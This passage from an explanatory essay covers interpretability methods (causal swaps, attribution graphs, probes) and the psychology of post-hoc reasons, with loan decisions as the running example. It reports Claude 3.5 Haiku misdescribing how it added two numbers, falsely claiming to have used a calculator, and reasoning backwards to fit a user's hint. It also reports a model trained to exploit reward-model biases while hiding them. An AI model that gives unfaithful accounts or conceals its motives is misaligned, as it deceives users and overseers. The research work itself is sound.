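An output of 12 after the swap from (4, 5, 6) fits any of the three partial sums, because each number in (4, 5, 6) is exactly 3 larger than the one it replaces. The swap from (4, 6, 9) tells them apart. To confirm the hypothesis fully, researchers would have to show that

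output on (x, y, z) with L taken from (x′, y′, z′) = x′ + y′ + z

for every pair of inputs, and run a similar test on the location that holds z. With digits from 0 to 9 there are 1,000 inputs and therefore a million ordered pairs.

The last row of the table shows why finding a quantity inside a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. Researchers often look for a quantity with a probe, a small model trained to read it from the activations. Geiger and colleagues construct a network in which one location holds x + y exactly, another holds the full total, and the output depends only on the total. A probe reads x + y perfectly at the first location, yet swapping the activations there doesn't change the output. So even if a probe can read an applicant's postcode from the bank's model, the model may have ignored it when deciding.

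Feature attribution has a different weakness. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that adds 3, 4, 5 and 2 by storing 3 + 4 in one place and 5 + 2 in another. Integrated Gradients assigns 7 to both places, so unlike swaps, it doesn't show which inputs went into which sum.

Trained networks rarely match a hypothesis perfectly, so researchers report the share of swaps on which the network and the hypothesis give the same output. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) calls this share interchange intervention accuracy. Geiger and colleagues used swaps to test a language model called BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when both are full of words like "every" and "not". They found that BERT, which was right 88% of the time, partly followed the structure of a logical method that compares matching phrases and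 combines the results. A weaker network, right 46% of the time, showed no such structure. However, the researchers had partly taught BERT these steps, because its training examples included matching phrases with the correct relation between them. Without these examples, its accuracy fell to about 55%.

In larger models a quantity may be spread over many neurons, so there is no single location to swap. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how a Llama model reasons about concepts that repeat in a cycle, uses an algorithm to search for the combination of activations that, when swapped, best produces the predicted outputs. Some search is necessary, but it makes the test easier to pass, because a flexible enough search might find a match for a false hypothesis. The final check should therefore use different swaps from the search.

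### Following answers through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Swaps can test a hypothesis, but somebody has to think of it first. Attribution graphs are a way to generate hypotheses. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, where they work. The method goes roughly like this:

1. Train a replacement model that imitates part of the original using 30 million features. Only a few features are active at once, and many respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.
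2. Run a prompt and calculate how strongly each active feature pushes on the others and on the output. "Error nodes" stand for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce.
3. Remove the weak connections, label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group features with similar labels.
4. Go back to the original model, suppress or swap some of these groups, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

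For example, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", as expected if it was using the state as an intermediate step.

#### 36 + 59

When asked for 36 + 59, the model correctly answered 95. The graph contained two main paths. One roughly estimated the sum, with a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. The other computed only the last digit, using a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

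The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It said that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation too, and found the same features as before. Carrying the 1 is a good justification for the answer, and anyone can check it, but it is a rationalisation of what the model did. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate training process.

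The interventions mostly supported the two-path account. Suppressing the last-digit features left the rough estimate mostly intact, and suppressing the rough features didn't change the last digit. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the 6, the model answered 98, as if both numbers had ended in 9. That answer alone doesn't rule out carrying, because carrying also gives 98 for 39 + 59. A sharper test would swap in the last-digit features from 30 + 50. If the model carries, it should answer 80, because the units add up to 0 with nothing to carry, but if it combines a last digit with a separate estimate near 92, it should answer 90.

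#### A cosine that fits the hint

In another test, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. It cannot calculate such a cosine directly. When given no hint, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of real calculation. The researchers compare this to bullshitting in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is making things up without caring whether they are true.

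In a second version, the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The right answer is about 3.8, if the angle is in radians. The model wrote out its steps, gave the cosine as 0.8, and multiplied by 5 to get 4. According to the graph, it had worked backwards from the user's answer to get 0.8. Features for the user's 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 activated a feature for 4/5 = 0.8. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. The researchers also tried a similar problem with the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate. In that case, the graph showed the model taking the square root of 64, and it gave the right answer whatever the user suggested.

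The researchers also varied the hint in the cosine problem, and the model's reasoning always ended at the suggested answer. This experiment needs no access to the network, because anyone who saw the supposed cosine change with each hint would know that the model hadn't calculated it. The graph, however, could show the backward step from a single response, even though that response looks like ordinary working. But it didn't show why the model used the hint at all, and the researchers already had a clear guess about what they would find.

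#### A motive the model had learned to hide

Internal evidence is especially useful when training has discouraged a model from stating its reasons. Lindsey and colleagues examined one such model. Marks and colleagues had trained it to exploit biases in reward models, which score a language model's responses during training, and had penalised it for mentioning those biases. One bias was a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself.

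A feature for the biases was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried, but in only one of the 100 when the same text was given without the conversation format. When the model was about to add one of these extra verses, suppressing the bias features cut the chance that it would from about 48% to 12%. Such evidence would be hard to get by asking the model. However, the researchers already knew what the hidden goal was, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would find one they weren't looking for.

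### What activations add to the written reasoning

Attribution graphs take a lot of work for each prompt. Probes take less, and in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) used them to identify which steps of a chain of thought matter. They removed steps from correct solutions to mathematics problems and checked whether the model could still reach the right answer in at least four of five attempts. They also required the shortened text to be something the model might plausibly write, because otherwise the single sentence "The answer is 12" would count as a complete solution.

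To decide which steps to remove first, the researchers ranked them using the model's internal gradients, another language model's reading of the text, or a random order. The gradient ranking left the shortest solutions in nine of ten comparisons, but beat the random order by at most four percentage points. The language model's ranking did worse than the random order in all ten. Readers may therefore be poor judges of which steps the model needs.

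They then trained probes to tell important steps from removable ones. With equal numbers of each, guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probes were right at least 80% of the time, even though they used only activations from before the model had written any later steps. A language model that read the text was right at most 60% of the time. The researchers added several controls:

- Hiding the problem and the earlier steps lowered the probes' accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points.
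- A model using only surface features, such as a step's length and position, did much worse than the probes.
- Probes on a network with random parameters also did worse, though still better than guessing.
- Because the labels came from the gradient method, which itself uses the model's internals, the researchers repeated the test with other labels.

The comparison with the text reader was uneven, since the probes had trained on thousands of labelled steps and the reader on none. A text model trained on the labels scored between the two. When the researchers fed one model's reasoning to a different model, probes on the second model's activations worked just as well, so the probes probably weren't detecting anything private to the model that wrote the reasoning. The second model could apparently extract much the same information from the text. These results make probes a promising tool for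 finding steps that are padding, but they are little evidence that probes could find a motive the text conceals.

Which steps count as important also depends on the test. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions by one model. When they interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer, calculations seemed to matter most. When they replaced a sentence and let the model continue 100 times, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered most. The results differ because a plan can make a later calculation almost inevitable. They also blocked the model from attending to particular sentences and measured the effect on later ones. These effects had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those from replacing sentences, although the correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 solutions.

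#### What a model is able to report

A network may be unable to put some of its computation into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues argue that only a privileged part of a model's computation is available for reporting and deliberate reasoning. They find this part with a "Jacobian lens". According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures an activation's average causal effect, across many contexts, on what the model later writes. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory of the human brain inspired the work, place these reportable activations in a band of middle layers.

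This could explain the addition case if the model's memorised sums lie outside the reportable part. That is a guess, but researchers could check it by applying the lens to 36 + 59. The lens also can't establish that a reason is faithful, because the model may be able to report an activation that didn't affect the decision, and an effect averaged over many contexts may be absent in the applicant's case.

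#### Training models to describe themselves

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues used existing interpretability methods to produce tens of thousands of examples, then trained models to describe what their features represent, what changing an activation would do, and which parts of the input affected the output. The models could answer some new questions of these kinds. As a control, the researchers trained other models to explain the same computations. A model generally explained itself better than a different model did, even a more capable one, which suggests that access to its own activations helped.

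A model that describes its own computation needs a more specific skill than writing a convincing paragraph, because researchers can compare each answer with an experiment. If the model says that removing the income figure would reverse its decision, they can remove the figure and see whether the decision changes. Descriptions of the network's internal features are harder to check, because the training examples come from fallible methods and a model that learns to reproduce a wrong label will still score well.

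*CAuSE* (2025) trains a system to explain classifiers in ordinary language. During training, it makes the same kind of swap in two corresponding networks and penalises differences between their outputs. This encourages the explaining system to share the classifier's causal structure.

### Networks with fewer connections

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to interpret. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* describes one method, in which researchers choose an algorithm and train the network to respond as the algorithm would when they swap in internal values from a different input. This requires a suitable algorithm, which researchers rarely have for a task like judging loan applications.

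Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took a more general approach in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025). Most language models are transformers, a type of network whose parameters are mostly weights, which set how strongly one part affects another. In an ordinary transformer almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to many others and may take part in many unrelated tasks. Gao and colleagues forced most weights to be exactly zero during training, which left each neuron with only a few connections.

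The researchers then removed every part of the network that a simple task didn't need and studied what was left. One task was to close quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A small group of parts did this in steps that people could follow. One neuron detected a quotation mark, another registered whether it was single or double, and a later part copied that information to the end of the text. This method tries to build decomposability into the network, and for this task it largely worked.

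For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero made its parts easier to understand but made it worse at predicting text. Making the network larger improved the trade-off, but the researchers found it hard to keep models understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Even GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has about 124 million parameters. Readable models for tables of data often lose little accuracy, but a language model the bank could read in this way would be far less capable than the one it would want to use.

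### Missing computation, backup routes and wrong labels

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even these successes captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The graphs treat attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text, as fixed, so they can't explain why it moves particular information. When Anthropic's researchers traced the answer to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph connected the model's "B" to the B in the prompt but didn't show how the model determined that B was correct. Most hint tests use multiple-choice questions, so the graphs could miss the step those tests are meant to examine.

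This makes negative results weak. A graph might show no sign of postcode even though the network used it. Lindsey and colleagues say similarly that failing to find a safety problem should lower the estimated danger only modestly. But if a graph shows that a stated calculation never happened and an intervention confirms it, that is good evidence that the stated reason is false.

Suppressing one part of a network may not reveal its role if the network can reach the same answer by another route. Deleting steps from a chain of thought has the same problem. The graph for Dallas had both a direct connection from Dallas to Austin and a path through Texas, so suppressing only one might leave the answer unchanged. Suppressing both together would reveal them, but 100 candidate parts make 4,950 pairs to test, and there may be more than two routes. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working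 in parallel on almost every prompt.

Parallel routes also make it hard to identify a single reason for an answer. The model with the hidden goal had learned to recommend chocolate in recipes, and when asked for the best ingredient for a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Features for ordinary cooking contributed most to this answer, and the bias features contributed only weakly. Yet reversing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". An explanation that mentioned only one of these routes would be partly right.

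People choose labels such as "Texas" or "numbers ending in 6" by looking at the texts that activate a feature and deciding what they have in common. A label is therefore a post-hoc explanation of one part of the network, and it can be plausible without being faithful. The researchers chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results. They also relied mainly on changes in the model's output, because their way of intervening guarantees some of the predicted effects between features.

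A good test of a label is whether it predicts what happens in a new context. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in a list of academic references, just before the model gave the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's answer changed to 1998, as the labels predicted. The labels did less well on the original sum, 36 + 59. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the 9 in 59, the model answered 91, instead of the 92 it would have reached by treating both numbers as if they ended in 6.

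## Why do people accept reasons produced after the fact?

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using one method, then said it had used a different one, the method that schools teach. Since the 1930s, psychologists have recorded people similarly misdescribing how they made their own decisions. They have also studied why listeners find such accounts convincing.

### Explaining one's own choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which researchers posing as consumer surveyors asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The passers-by preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

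The design resembles a hint test, but the effect of position is visible only in the group as a whole. Some people who picked the right-most pair would have picked it in any position, so nobody can tell which individuals left out the real cause of their choice.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and were later asked to name things such as a detergent. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide". On average, such pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs, but almost none of them gave a pair as the reason for an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students said that the words had probably influenced them, but these may not have been the students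 who were actually influenced. For some answers nobody reported an influence, and for one, 2.4 times as many students reported an influence as were estimated to have been influenced.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically thought of the pendulum within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord. Some people had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found to be no help. They all credited the twirling and denied that the moving cord had helped.

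People can also reverse cause and effect. Students watched one of two interviews with the same teacher, who was warm in one and cold in the other. His looks, accent and mannerisms were the same in both. Most of those who saw the cold version found these traits irritating. They said the traits had made them dislike him, when their dislike had made the traits irritating.

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly lead to it, using common beliefs about why people do things, rather than by looking back at how they made it. For example, a twirling weight seems more likely than a moving cord to suggest the idea of a pendulum, so people may credit the weight. On this theory, a stranger who knows only the outline of the situation should explain the choice as well as the person who made it.

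Nisbett and Bellows tested this prediction. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job and judged her in four ways. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They then compared the effects readers reported with the details' actual effects, and with the guesses of people who had never seen the file.

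| Judgement | Correlation of readers' reports with real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligent she was | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How likeable she was | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, where most people already know what is supposed to count, and the outsiders were just as accurate. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

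The table is weaker evidence than it looks, because each correlation compares group averages over only five details. Critics who reanalysed the data found evidence that readers did have some access to their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may also have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

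### Choice blindness

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to show that a particular person's explanation was false. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

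People immediately noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13%. Counting swaps that people said afterwards they had noticed, the figure was at most 26%. People detected more swaps when they had unlimited time to look, but they did no better when the two faces were very different.

Some participants gave reasons that referred to features only the swapped-in face had. One person who had picked a blonde woman explained that he liked dark hair, which cannot have been why he picked her. A few people described the face they had originally chosen, praising her smile while holding a photograph of a different, solemn-looking woman. Many answers were too general to tell which face they described. Raters who didn't know which choices were real scored the reasons for emotion, detail and certainty. The scores for real and swapped choices did not differ, so a listener could not have used the speaker's confidence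 to tell them apart.

Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swaps but were too embarrassed to say so. Indifference to strangers' faces may not explain the results either, because the same group later found a similar effect with food and drink. They offered shoppers two jams or two teas, switched the samples, and asked them to explain their preference. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed the wording of two statements in a survey of moral opinions after people had filled it in. When asked to discuss their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view.

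Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that ordinary explanations are mostly invented too, but the experiments don't show this. A woman who explains why she chose a face may simply look at it and say what is attractive about it. Normally it is the face she chose, and the features she names may well be the ones that appealed to her. This method fails when somebody has switched the photograph, because she doesn't check her answer against a memory of choosing.

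### What the left hemisphere made up

Split-brain patients provide the clearest cases of a person explaining an action without any access to its cause. Surgeons treated these patients' epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main connection between the brain's two hemispheres. Afterwards, what a patient sees on the left reaches only the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand but usually cannot speak. The left hemisphere, which can speak, receives what the patient sees on the right.

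In *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), Michael Gazzaniga describes an experiment he did with Joseph LeDoux. They showed a patient's left hemisphere a bird's foot and his right hemisphere a snowstorm, then had him point to related pictures. His right hand picked a chicken, to go with the foot, and his left hand picked a shovel, to go with the snow. When they asked about the shovel, only the left hemisphere could answer, and it had not seen the snow. The patient replied at once that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. *A little history goes a long way* recounts a similar test, in which researchers flashed the command "stand up" to a patient's right hemisphere. He stood and explained that he had needed to stretch.

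Gazzaniga calls the source of these stories the "interpreter" and thinks everyone has one. He supports this with a guessing game in which a light appears at the top of a screen 80% of the time and at the bottom 20% of the time, in random order. A player who always guesses "top" is right 80% of the time, and rats tend to play this way. People look for a pattern and guess "top" on 80% of the turns, so they are right only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. According to Gazzaniga, the right hemisphere plays like the rats, while the left searches for a pattern and always produces a theory.

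These patients are few and their brains are unusual, so it's risky to generalise from them. *Reason and less* warns that the differences between them and ordinary people who misreport their reasons may outweigh the similarities. The patient with the shovel had no way of finding out about the snow, whereas the shoppers could see where the stockings lay but didn't think it relevant.

### When people do know their reasons

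In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied that psychologists were asking people for the wrong information. They argued that people can reliably report what they were paying attention to at the time, because it passed through short-term memory. When asked about something they never attended to, people have to infer an answer, and they are often wrong.

Their theory implies that timing and wording matter. A person who thinks aloud while solving a problem only has to say what is already in mind. A person who has finished forty problems and is then asked "How did you do these?" has to piece together a general account from patchy memories, and some steps may have become automatic with practice and left nothing to remember. Specific answers are also better evidence than general ones. Someone who says she broke a problem into smaller goals may be guessing, but if she immediately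 names the goals and they fit the rest of her behaviour, it is hard to see how she could have named them without remembering them.

The best recent evidence supports people who accept reasons given after the fact. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes that differed in nine ways, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Each person then rated how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers used the choices to estimate how much it had actually mattered. The average correlation between the ratings and the estimates was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. For choices between films, it was 0.57.

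About half the people in the home studies had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. Excluding them, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate at naming the method they had used to combine the features. Between 35% and 47% got it fully right, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

Morris and colleagues also applied the test that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. They showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The choosers got no such bonus, but their reports still explained two to five times as much of the variation in the real weights as the observers' reports did. The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and their average prediction was 0.44.

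A student thesis found much less self-knowledge. Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that varied in nine ways, and only 12.9% correctly named the factor that mattered most to them, compared with about 11% expected from random guessing. But 27 choices are few for estimating how much each of nine factors matters to a person, so some of the people counted as wrong may have been right about themselves.

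Morris and colleagues told people at the start to notice how they were choosing, and the features were all things a person might sensibly care about. In the older experiments, people missed causes that hardly anyone would attend to, such as an object's place in a row. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) adds that the stocking study tested whether people knew what had *caused* their decision, rather than whether they could observe themselves deciding.

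A loan officer can probably report that late payments strongly influenced her decision, because she was trained to look for them and was thinking about them when she read the file. She probably cannot report that the applicant looked worse because the previous file was excellent. Nisbett and Wilson list such contrasts among the influences people are especially likely to miss. They also think people are most confident about a cause when it is noticeable and plausible and there are few alternatives, whether or not it had any effect. So the officer would feel equally sure of her reasons whether the late payments or the previous file had influenced her.

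### An empty reason at the photocopier

People also accept poor reasons from others, at least when little depends on them. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer et al., 1978), experimenters approached 120 people at a university photocopier and asked to go first. Some gave no reason, some said they were in a rush, and some gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

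| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Large favour | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

Popular accounts often leave out the second row, where the empty reason made no difference. The gap in the first row is a difference of five people. If empty reasons had no effect, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Valerie Folkes (1985) repeated part of the experiment in *Mindlessness or Mindfulness?* and found that people were more willing to help when the reason was something outside the asker's control, so they must have been listening to the reason itself. Langer's group disputed her interpretation.

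People can sensibly accept a reason without examining it closely when the favour takes only a minute. An applicant who needs a loan has much more to lose, so she is unlikely to be satisfied with "because your application did not succeed". But an employee who approves hundreds of machine decisions a day, none of which affects him personally, may examine each reason as little as people do when asked for a small favour.

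### Feeling that one understands

Even people who examine an explanation may overestimate how well they understand it. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked students to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and locks. The students rated their understanding lower after they had to write out, step by step, how some of the devices worked. The researchers called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker, or absent, when people rated their knowledge of facts, procedures or film plots.

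Rozenblit and Keil suggest that people mistake what they could work out with the device in front of them for what they already know. People also rarely have to explain a mechanism in full, so they seldom discover the gaps in their knowledge. Someone who can name the parts of a lock may feel she knows how the lock works.

Giving reasons doesn't seem to expose the illusion of understanding the way explaining a mechanism does. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach and colleagues (2013) asked people about policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Explaining how a policy would work made people less sure that they understood it and moderated their opinions, but listing their reasons for supporting or opposing it did not. When Crawford and Ruscio (2021) tried three times to repeat the result, people again reported less understanding after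 explaining the mechanism, but their opinions were as extreme as before. This suggests that an officer at the bank who can list five reasons for trusting a model may not have noticed that she doesn't understand how it works.

Irrelevant detail can also make a bad explanation more satisfying. Weisberg and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each with either a good explanation or a circular one that restated the finding. Half the explanations also mentioned a brain area, which added nothing to the logic. The 81 people with no training in the subject rated the circular explanations at about −0.7 without the brain area and about +0.2 with it, on a scale from −3 to +3. Mentioning a brain area hardly changed their ratings of the good explanations. Students taking a neuroscience course were also susceptible,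 but 48 experts were not.

Later experiments have confirmed the effect. The brain sentences made explanations longer, and a 2015 follow-up by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins found that people prefer longer explanations but that neuroscience adds to the appeal. When participants compared two explanations directly, they usually picked the better one, except when only the worse one mentioned the brain. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) found a similar preference in other sciences for explanations that referred to a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of biology. People may assume that smaller parts are closer to the real cause. If so, a bank's paragraph might seem more convincing if it mentioned "nonlinear interactions in the model", even if the applicant learned nothing from the phrase.

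### Why accepting reasons can be sensible

People exchange reasons all the time, even though they often invent and overrate them. In *Why Do Humans Reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) argue that reasoning evolved to help people justify themselves and persuade others in conversation. Speakers can be biased and careless because listeners who disagree will point out the flaws. Listeners need to be more demanding, or they would be easily misled.

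Trouche and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, using a method from the choice-blindness experiments. People solved short logic problems and wrote arguments for their answers. Later they judged arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. Of those who didn't recognise their own argument, more than half rejected it, and they were more likely to reject it if their answer had been wrong.

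Group discussion can also improve answers a great deal. In a well-known puzzle, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and people must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most people pick E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. Moshman and Geil (1998) found that about 9% of people working alone got this right, compared with about three-quarters of groups. Anyone who hears the argument for the 7 can check it, however the speaker came up with it. The theory gives much less reason to expect improvement when listeners can't check the argument or already like the conclusion.

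Cushman (2020) argues in *Rationalization Is Rational* that rationalisation can benefit the person who does it. Much of what people do comes from instinct, habit or social norms, which may contain useful information that nobody has put into words. By inventing beliefs that would have made an action sensible, a person can turn some of that information into a form they can reason with. For example, a loan officer may have a habit of phoning the employers of applicants who have just changed jobs. Asked why, she says that new employees sometimes overstate their pay. That may not be how the habit started, but it may be true, and it would give her a reason to check the income of self-employed applicants too.

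This works only if the habit was a good one. If she had habitually refused people from one part of town, her rationalisation would turn a prejudice into a belief about credit risk. People can even learn from choices they never made. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose again between faces that had been swapped after an earlier choice. People now tended to prefer the face they had originally rejected, although they had nothing to learn from the "choice" they had explained, because the experimenter had made it.

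### When a fluent reason is no evidence

Among people, a good reason is often some evidence that the speaker is right. It usually takes knowledge of the subject to produce one, and the same knowledge helps with the decision. The speaker also takes a risk, since a colleague who checks the reason may find it false and remember. The strength of this evidence depends on how often people produce such reasons for right and for wrong decisions:

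odds of being right after hearing the reason = odds before × P(reason | right) / P(reason | wrong)

Suppose 70% of an officer's refusals are right, and she can give a convincing reason for 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Hearing a convincing reason then triples the odds that she is right, from 7:3 to 7:1, which raises the chance from 70% to 87.5%. Now suppose a bank's text generator writes an equally convincing paragraph for 95% of refusals, whether they are right or wrong. Reading that paragraph leaves the chance that the refusal is right at 70%.

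We can't infer that a conclusion is right from a fluent reason if the speaker could have produced one just as easily for a wrong conclusion. This can happen with people too. A press officer, for example, may be able to defend any decision the company makes. In the choice-blindness experiment, a listener also could not tell from the quality of the reasons which choices were real.

Language models come close to this condition on many tasks. They learned from a huge amount of text in which people argue, and the hint tests showed that they can argue for wrong answers too. A model can write a paragraph defending a wrong refusal as quickly as one defending a right refusal, and it has no reputation among colleagues to lose. Because of her experience with people, the applicant may still take a well-written paragraph as a sign that somebody competent considered her case.

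How strongly a convincing reason supports a decision depends on the task and the reader. It is hard for anyone, including a model, to write a proof of a false theorem that a mathematician will accept. An applicant who is merely convinced by a bank's explanation for refusing her learns little about whether the refusal was right. If she checks the stated income against her payslip, some wrong refusals will fail the check, so an explanation that passes is evidence that the refusal was right.

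## Do explanations help people tell good machine decisions from bad ones?

Suppose the bank's model now only makes recommendations, and a loan officer decides. The bank attaches an explanation to each recommendation, hoping this will help her catch some of the model's mistakes. Researchers have tested whether explanations help in this way by giving people machine advice with and without them and counting how often people decided correctly.

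### Why counting agreement is misleading

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines reliance as appropriate when a person accepts a correct prediction or corrects an incorrect one. It measures over-reliance as the share of incorrect predictions that people accept. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake of rejecting a correct prediction.

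Here is an invented example with 100 loan applications. The model is right about 80 of them and wrong about 20.

| | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Total accepted | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 72 | 76 |
| Persuasive explanation | 72 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 88 | 76 |
| Informative explanation | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 | 92 |
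| Officer accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100 | 80 |

The persuasive explanation leads the officer to accept eight more right recommendations and eight more wrong ones, so she agrees with the model much more often but her decisions are no better.

An explanation can increase the number of correct decisions even when it makes people worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Suppose the model were right 90 times instead of 80, and the officer accepted the same percentages of right and wrong recommendations as before. The persuasive explanation would then raise her correct decisions from 78 to 83, because she would accept more recommendations from a model that is usually right. The bank would get 90 correct decisions if it followed the model every time.

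In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that, throughout the earlier research they reviewed, people did better with a model's help than alone, but worse than the model by itself. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with a model's help, but the model alone was right 87% of the time. Many researchers therefore look for complementary performance, where the person and the machine together do better than either would alone.

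*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to judging a person's reliance on a model by how each case turns out. Suppose a loan officer follows a model's advice to approve two identical applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. By the usual definition, she was right to follow the model in the first case and wrong in the second, although she could not have told them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate when the person follows either the model or their own judgment, whichever is *expected* to do better.

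This is a good objection to blaming the officer for a single default. It matters less in an experiment with many cases, because someone who accepts right advice much more often than wrong advice must have some way of telling them apart. But acceptance rates don't determine final accuracy when there are more than two options, since a person can reject a wrong answer and then choose another wrong one. Fok and Weld give the example of two people who can always tell whether a model is right, using a model that is right 10% of the time. Working alone, one person is right in 80% of cases and the other in 50%. With the model, they reach 82% and 55%. Experiments therefore need to report final accuracy as well as acceptance rates.

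### Apartment prices and an extra bathroom

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran the most careful test of transparency itself in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). Across four experiments, 3,800 participants in total estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not pick them to fit the results.

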